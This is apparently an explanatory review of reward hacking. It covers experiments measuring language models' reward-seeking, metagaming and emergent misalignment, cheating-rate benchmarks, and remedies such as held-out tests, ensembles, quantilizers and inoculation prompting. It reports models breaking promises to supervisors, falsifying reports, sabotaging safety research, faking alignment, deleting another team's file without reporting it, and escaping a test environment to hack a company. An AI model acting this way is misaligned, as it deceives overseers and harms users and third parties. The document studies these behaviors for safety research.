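The move to the remaining loophole also has two possible explanations. The model may have been pursuing reward and looked for whatever still worked. Or it may have had three separate cheating habits and ended up using the open loophole because training no longer rewarded the other two. The model became better at explaining each remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit increased, which suggests that reasoning played some part. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to change what a model believes about its reward without rewarding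 it for anything new.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught a language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. In new situations, it also did other things it believed reward models would score highly, including some it had never been rewarded for. Habits reinforced by reward can't easily explain those unrewarded behaviors. But the researchers had set out to create a model that sought high scores from reward models, so the experiment shows that such a model is possible, not that ordinary training produces one.

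*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure reward-seeking that works on models whose aims are unknown. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fictional news articles, papers and memos about what graders reward. They then trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims. For example, one copy learned that graders reward single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse.

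The opposing preference matters because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever graders reward. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in the instructions, because models can recognize such statements as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and chose the users' style.

The grader gap measures how far the model sides with the grader:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party wants the opposite) − (rate of f when the grader wants the opposite and the other party wants f)

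Here f is a feature of the model's work, such as the use of single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences out of habit would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities. None had received safety training. The researchers used three matters of coding style to create conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. They also created conflicts among users, the leadership and the law.

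They averaged the results on a logarithmic scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate p already near 100% has little room to rise. On this scale, an increase from 50% to 73% counts about as much as one from 90% to 96%. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew from the early version of the model to the late one in every comparison that involved the grader. It changed much less in the other comparisons, so the model had not simply become more responsive to preferences in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain in some comparisons on longer tasks.

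### Promises to a supervisor

A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The model broke its promise at these rates:

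| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Learning that its leaders wanted honesty barely changed this behavior, but learning that its grader wanted honesty nearly stopped it. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made it think more about honesty in general. They found a similar difference between the two versions in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

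To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since that version still favored users more than the original model did.

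They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The average grader gap on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Redwood had also judged that Kimi learned to hack less thoroughly. The style had nothing to do with cheating, so the gpt-oss result suggests that training a model to cheat on tests can make it cater more to its grader's preferences in general.

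### Other explanations for the grader gap

Some critics doubt that these results show much disloyalty. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so nobody had taught them to put the developer's wishes first. A strict policy on quotation marks is also an odd thing for a company's leaders to have, and a sensible model might ignore it. These objections are less convincing for the promise test, in which the leaders' demand for honesty was reasonable. And the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public, already had a gap of 33 points.

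The late version of o3 may also have absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because it reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither possibility explained the growth. Comparisons without the grader changed little, which supports their conclusion.

A more serious problem is that models don't always recall both preferences. In one published example, the late version mentioned graders' preference for single quotation marks but not leaders' preference for double ones. If this happened often, part of the gap would reflect which preference the model recalled rather than a choice between the two. Reinforcement learning might make facts about graders easier to recall without making the model give more weight to graders' preferences. The researchers acknowledge that recall was low in some tests.

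Other critics point to everyday use, where some people find that these models keep overstating their success even after a user has asked for candor. A model that was flexibly seeking approval would adapt to that user, so this looks more like a habit. Both accounts could be right, because a model might reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training and fall back on habits elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings, and their evidence of reward-seeking comes mostly from coding.

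The method can't distinguish a schemer from a model that values approval for its own sake. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes scheming as the less likely explanation for current models, which seem to please graders without an ulterior purpose.

### Reasoning about graders

A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model filling in a company's safety log might reason about whether a hidden program will search its answer for certain keywords.

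Metagaming increased during o3's training, on tests of both its abilities and its alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in the log test, where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

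Safety training had mixed effects. OpenAI compared the late version of o3 with the model it later released:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Keeping a log under pressure to falsify it | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

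OpenAI doesn't know whether the log test's apparent success means the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Models do sometimes reason about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of such reasoning in the model's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing such activity lowered the reward the model earned in training. Anthropic says the effects were mostly on style and presentation, with no great increase in misbehavior.

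Metagaming is weak evidence about a model's aims. Anyone given a strange assignment might wonder who wrote it and why, and critics of the term argue that the boundary of a "scenario" often exists only in its author's mind. OpenAI agrees that metagaming is not harmful in itself. For instance, in the test with the impossible coding task, a model might consider hidden checks and then report honestly that it had failed. Højmark and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that a model can reason about its grader and then disregard what the grader rewards.

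Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of its staff's coding sessions.

### Whether cheating leads to other misbehavior

A model trained on a flawed reward may learn more than habits and reward-seeking. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. They had already trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, and it soon cheated pervasively. Once it cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it also began to behave worse on six tests of other misbehavior. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and pretended to share its developers' aims.

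Neither of the main theories clearly predicts this. A habit of cheating on code tests shouldn't lead a model to frame a colleague, and a model that pursued only a high score usually wouldn't raise its score by doing so. The model may instead have learned something broader about what kind of agent it was. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the other misbehavior was much less likely to follow. This supports the broader explanation and suggests that how the model interpreted cheating mattered as well as the cheating itself.

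That meaning may be hard to instill in advance. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They then trained it on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests it could pass only by cheating. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehavior. Beliefs from synthetic documents can therefore change a choice about coding style, as in Højmark and colleagues' study, without affecting how a model generalizes from its own cheating.

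Other evidence suggests that cheating is also linked to wider misbehavior outside MacDiarmid and colleagues' setup. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. Beigi and colleagues tested their coding model with questions unrelated to code. Across stages of training, its ability score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers. Both rose during training, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. The ability score rose about 45 steps earlier, but that doesn't establish a cause either.

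OpenAI, by contrast, ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 before its safety training and found no such misbehavior. The two results are compatible because o3 had seldom managed to cheat during that earlier training. They also suggest that a model can think a great deal about graders without becoming generally malicious.

### How often released models cheat

The experiments above mostly used unfinished models or ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often released models cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, and its own figures and InternetUA's report include these:

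| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported it. That was bad service, but carelessness could explain it as easily as a wish for a high score. A high cheating rate therefore doesn't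 establish that a model seeks reward.

The differences between models are large enough to matter to anyone choosing one. They also show that training a capable model with reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make it cheat often. Three months earlier, Rogero (2026) concluded in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. In Gray Swan's results, some of the most capable models cheated least, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models cheat more. But cheating could become both rarer and more sophisticated, and sophisticated cheating is harder to count.

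*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, because both human inspectors and language models can be unreliable at spotting this. This makes the count of exploits more reliable for those loopholes, but agents may also find others that nobody planted.

### What a low rate reveals about a model's goals

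A rate of 0.8% is good evidence that a model doesn't take every opportunity to cheat that it recognizes, at least in situations like Gray Swan's, but it is weaker evidence about why. A model that wants to serve its user will rarely cheat, and so will a reward-seeker that expects its grader to check for cheating. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only those attempts might have thought it trustworthy.

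The average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A model that cheated every time in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario would get the same score. The first model might have one specific flaw that its developers could find and remove, while the second might have a weak general tendency to cheat.

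Cheating rates also count every instance equally, however serious it is. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A model that does something like this once in 10,000 runs would probably not do it in a few hundred runs, but would do it about 100 times in a million. In September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

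Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat when they work in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen anyone's work before.

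A reward-seeker would learn from a teammate's success that the grader accepts cheating, but it should avoid a cheat that the grader has rejected. Most agents in Vaid's experiments nevertheless copied cheats labeled as rejected. Even more copied cheats labeled as accepted, so the grader's verdict did influence them, but much of the remaining copying looks like imitation.

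## Ways to notice and narrow the gap between proxy and goal

A developer can find out whether a coding agent is solving problems or only passing tests by keeping some of the tests out of training. Suppose the agent earns its reward on one set of visible tests, and the developer also runs a second, held-out set that never affects the reward. The numbers here are invented:

| Training step | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Difference |
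|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 39% | 1 point |
| 100 | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| 200 | 75% | 62% | 13 points |
| 300 | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
| 400 | 95% | 41% | 54 points |

Until step 200, the agent improves, though the visible tests overstate how much. After that, its programs get worse while its reward keeps rising, which is proxy failure. The growing gap between the visible and held-out pass rates gives some warning, because it reaches 13 points before the held-out rate starts to fall. The 4-point gap at step 100 could be chance, because a pass rate near 50% on 200 independent held-out tests has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

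Rewarding the agent for passing the held-out tests too could help for a while, since more tests are harder to cheat, but the developer could then no longer detect cheating by comparing scores on the two sets. If the agent later passes 94% of both, it may have learned to solve the problems or to special-case every test, and only new tests could reveal which. Repeatedly choosing the version of the agent with the best held-out score also makes that score less reliable, because the winner's score is partly luck.

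Held-out tests also have to cover what the developer wants. If neither the visible tests nor the held-out tests check for security, an insecure program can pass both. A model can also get a good hidden score through a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for the intended behavior in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In one world, the hidden score measured whether a model would let itself be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked onto it.

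Noticing a gap between proxy and goal isn't enough to close it. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened, and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix it.

### Using several proxies at once

One way to make a reward harder to exploit is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and tried three ways of combining their scores. Suppose the five give answer A scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 16, and all give answer B a 7:

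| Combined score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 7 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0 | 7 |

The average ranks A higher because one reward model scores it far too high. The other two methods rank B higher because they penalize disagreement or ignore the outlier.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true judge, as Gao and colleagues had. They also mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs, because human raters disagree about that often. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The true score did not decline with the two cautious methods, but it did with averaging when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods still needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single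 reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which held back its performance considerably.

An ensemble of reward models needs no information about the goal beyond the raters' existing judgments, but it can reveal only where those judgments leave room for disagreement. If the raters preferred long answers, all five models will probably score long answers higher. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of training did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage, like those of Coste and colleagues. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging cancels independent errors but leaves any shared bias in place.

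### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model showed how a fixed proxy starves whatever it omits, also proposed changing the proxy along the way. Their rule uses each feature's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (gain in the goal from a little more of the feature) / (resources it takes)

At each stage, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive features, and the system must leave the others unchanged.

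In the website example, revenue and engagement started at 3, with a sensitivity of 1/6, and diversity and well-being at 6, with a sensitivity of 1/12. Suppose the designers first reward the sum of revenue and well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the system does best by bringing both to 5.24, which raises the total of all four features from 18 to 19.5. Engagement is now the most sensitive feature and diversity the least, so the designers reward those two next. Both settle at 4.74, for a total of 19.97. The maximum possible total is 20, and the fixed proxy ended with a total of 14.1.

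Neth objects that the rule depends on the same measurements that designers needed a proxy to replace. They left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, but the rule eventually requires them to reward it. They must also know how much each feature contributes to the goal and hold constant some features they may be unable to observe. The proof that the rule reaches the best state also relies on Compactness, the condition he finds too strong.

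Neth thinks people can sometimes avoid proxy failure by changing proxies. For example, when an AI system succeeds on an intelligence test and skeptics propose another test, people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth considers changing the test reasonable if the old one turned out to be an imperfect proxy. It seems less reasonable if the skeptics' only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it.

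### Stopping when the goal gets worse

Neth also suggests a rule that requires less knowledge. The planner pursues the best available proxy, stops when results on the true goal start to get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The planner only needs to know whether those results are improving. In the coding agent example, the developer would return to the version from step 200. The rule may never lead to the best state, and it can't prevent a loss if the first step does harm.

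Even the direction of change can be hard to judge. After a city speeds up its traffic, planners may not notice for years that fewer children walk to school. Things can also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a flood, and planners may then abandon a proxy that was helping. With AI, the rule also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues doesn't require anyone to watch the goal during training. Instead, the developer must know the largest possible angle θ between the direction that improves the proxy and the direction that improves the goal. Training stops when

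(gain in the proxy) / (distance the policy moves) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's vector)

Beyond that point, at least one goal within the angle θ would get worse.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the proxy was x + y and the goal was x − y/2. The angle between them is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the proxy by 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. Continuing along the boundary toward (1, 3) raises it by only 1 per unit, so training stops at (1, 1), where the goal is highest on the path.

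The goal y − x/2 is at the same angle from the proxy, on the other side. For that goal, continuing to (1, 3) would have raised the true value from 0.5 to 2.5. Because the angle is the same for both goals, the rule stops training in either case. This caution is why it gave up so much reward in the researchers' tests. If the developer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the threshold would be 0.91, training would continue, and the true value for the original goal would fall to −0.5. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward, which may be expensive but aren't needed at every step of training.

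### Staying close to trusted behavior

Another approach is to limit how far a system departs from behavior that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed one version, the quantilizer, in 2016. It uses the proxy to rank the actions of a trusted source, such as a careful person, and picks at random from the top fraction. If it picks from the top 10%, no action is more than ten times as likely as it was from the trusted source. So if one in 10,000 of the source's actions would cause a disaster, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's would, however inaccurate the proxy is. A system that maximized the proxy might cause a disaster every time. But a one-in-1,000 risk is still serious for a system that acts thousands of times a day, and the method offers little protection if the trusted source is often careless.

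Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how much improvement such a limit can guarantee. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r when a trusted policy is acting. They call it reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the trusted policy earns. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

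Both gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is large when the new policy often does things that the trusted one rarely does. Choosing at random from the top half of trusted actions gives a χ² of 1, and choosing from the top 10% gives 9. If r is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Actions kept | Average proxy gain | χ² | Lower limit on the true gain |
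|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −4.1 |

Harder selection may still help, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

The usual KL penalty can miss rare but extreme changes, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a policy that occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. That policy's chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out.

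Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for penalizing changes in the situations a policy leads to, as well as in its actions. For example, a system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin could give slightly less each time to save money. Its actions would hardly change, but the patient's glucose could drift far outside the healthy range. These are some of their results, with the first two tasks in thousands:

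| True reward | Traffic control | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not given |

For the chatbot, penalizing actions and penalizing situations amount to the same thing.

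The penalties prevented the worst results. But the table gives each method's result at its best penalty strength, and finding that strength required the true reward. The theory suggests a strength based on r, and estimating r also requires some true rewards. Staying close to a mediocre policy can also rule out most of the possible improvement. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalty raised the true reward from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward reached −2.7.

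### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a stated reward as a clue to what its designer wanted. It assumes that the designer chose the reward because it led to good behavior in the situations the designer had in mind. The system then judges how probable each goal is:

P(goal | reward) ∝ P(goal) × P(designer chooses this reward | goal, training situations)

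Suppose a warehouse robot loses a point for every meter it travels, and its designer tested this reward only on dry floors. In a new building, the robot could save 5 meters by driving through a puddle, and it would do so if it took the reward literally. But the designer would have written the same reward whether puddles were harmless or would ruin a parcel worth 100 points, so the reward gives no evidence about whether puddles are harmful. If the robot estimates even a 10% chance that the puddle would ruin the parcel, it should go around, because the expected loss is 10 points and the shortcut saves only 5.

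Experiments in small grid worlds suggested that a robot can cause fewer harmful side effects if it is cautious about terrain its designer didn't anticipate. But this depends on a good model of the designer. If the designer of a delivery robot had seen puddles during testing and forgotten about them, the robot would wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. The robot must also have considered that puddles might matter. And if it treated every new thing as a possible disaster, it might never complete a delivery.

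### Remedies for language models

Sometimes developers know that their training examples contain a flaw but lack the resources to fix them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried adding an instruction that asks for the flaw to each example, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to learn to misbehave only when asked.

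In one experiment, researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2 on programs that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. They tried adding four different instructions to write code that would pass only that test, then checked the trained model's programs with two hidden tests as well. With two of the instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It apparently still learned from the cheating examples how to write valid code and follow instructions. Adding unrelated instructions worked much less well.

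Instructions that made a model misbehave more before training also tended to protect it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The exception was Qwen 2, which did not follow any of the instructions before training. Wording also made a large difference in an experiment on flattery, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

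Developers can only instruct a model to show a flaw during training if they know about the flaw, and it may come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with such an instruction behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers or including written reasoning reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

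A similar problem appeared when harmful examples were mixed with harmless ones. When 90% of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when it was asked to format its answers as Python code. Developers who check a model only on ordinary questions could easily miss this.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage of training. In models later trained on risky advice, this reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on questions like those in that training and from 41% to 17% on others. Inoculation prompting did better on the first kind of question and about as well on the second.

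Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, improve a model's written instructions rather than its weights. One model does the tasks. A second model reads the results and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions to earn more reward. If the second model finds a way to cheat, it usually has to write it into the instructions, where anyone can read it, whereas finding early signs of cheating inside a model takes special tests.

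The experiments used three tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. Instructions that led to frequent cheating described the cheating strategy more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning did. When another model deleted the passages describing the strategy, cheating and the flawed reward fell, while the true reward rose. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the task model, but in two of the three tasks no set of instructions fully matched the reward it reached.

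These results are encouraging for simple cheats that someone can recognize. Biddulph and Carroll told the editing model which cheat to remove, and in most of their experiments they explicitly asked the second model to look for cheats. The instructions may also omit a fault that the model already has. In an early version of one task, the model rarely criticized its own work whatever the instructions were, so the instructions didn't need to discourage criticism. In rare cases, instructions led indirectly to cheating without describing it.

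### Building better metrics for institutions

People can adapt to a metric as soon as they know what it rewards. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) therefore recommends that, before adopting a metric, its designers imagine how people might game it. An official in Hanoi who had tried this might have thought of people cutting the tails off live rats, and paid the bounty for whole carcasses instead of tails. That would have stopped the tail-cutting, but people could still have farmed rats for the bounty.

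Measuring more of the goal can also help. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, art counts for nothing. Even a crude measure, such as hours of art classes, makes the school less likely to drop art completely. But adding exams doesn't help if students can cheat on all of them in the same way, just as adding reward models doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Manheim also suggests keeping metrics secret, choosing them after the work is done, or selecting them at random. If a trick raises one of five measures by 10 points and the evaluator later picks one measure at random to count, the trick gains an average of 2 points. But these methods can seem unfair, and they give people less guidance about what to improve. An evaluator who chooses the metric afterward can also favor friends. Secret metrics tend to leak with repeated use, so they work best when the evaluator changes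 them each time, as schools do with exam questions.

An employer can limit optimization pressure by paying a fixed bonus for reaching a sales target instead of rewarding every sale. Staff then have less reason to pester customers after reaching the target. But a limit can become a target too, as when a regulator capped flight crews' working hours and airlines tried to schedule their crews as close to the cap as possible.

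In many cases, Manheim would rather use measurements for feedback than for rewards. For example, a company could use performance figures to find people who can mentor their colleagues. But a measure introduced for feedback may later be used for other purposes. British schools introduced a phonics check to find children who were struggling to read, and it soon became a way of grading teachers. Manheim also recommends setting dates to review each metric and dropping it if the distortion outweighs the benefit. This advice is sensible, but it is based mostly on examples, not on experiments that compare the methods.

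None of these methods would have shown Hanoi's officials whether the city had fewer rats. They could have found out by setting their own traps in the same sewers every month and counting the catch, without paying anyone for the result. Every remedy needs some information about the goal that doesn't come from the proxy, such as a held-out test, an expert's judgment or experience with a trusted policy. This information is also easy to corrupt. If the officials had started paying sewer workers for a low catch, the workers could have emptied the traps before the count, and the officials would have needed another way to check.
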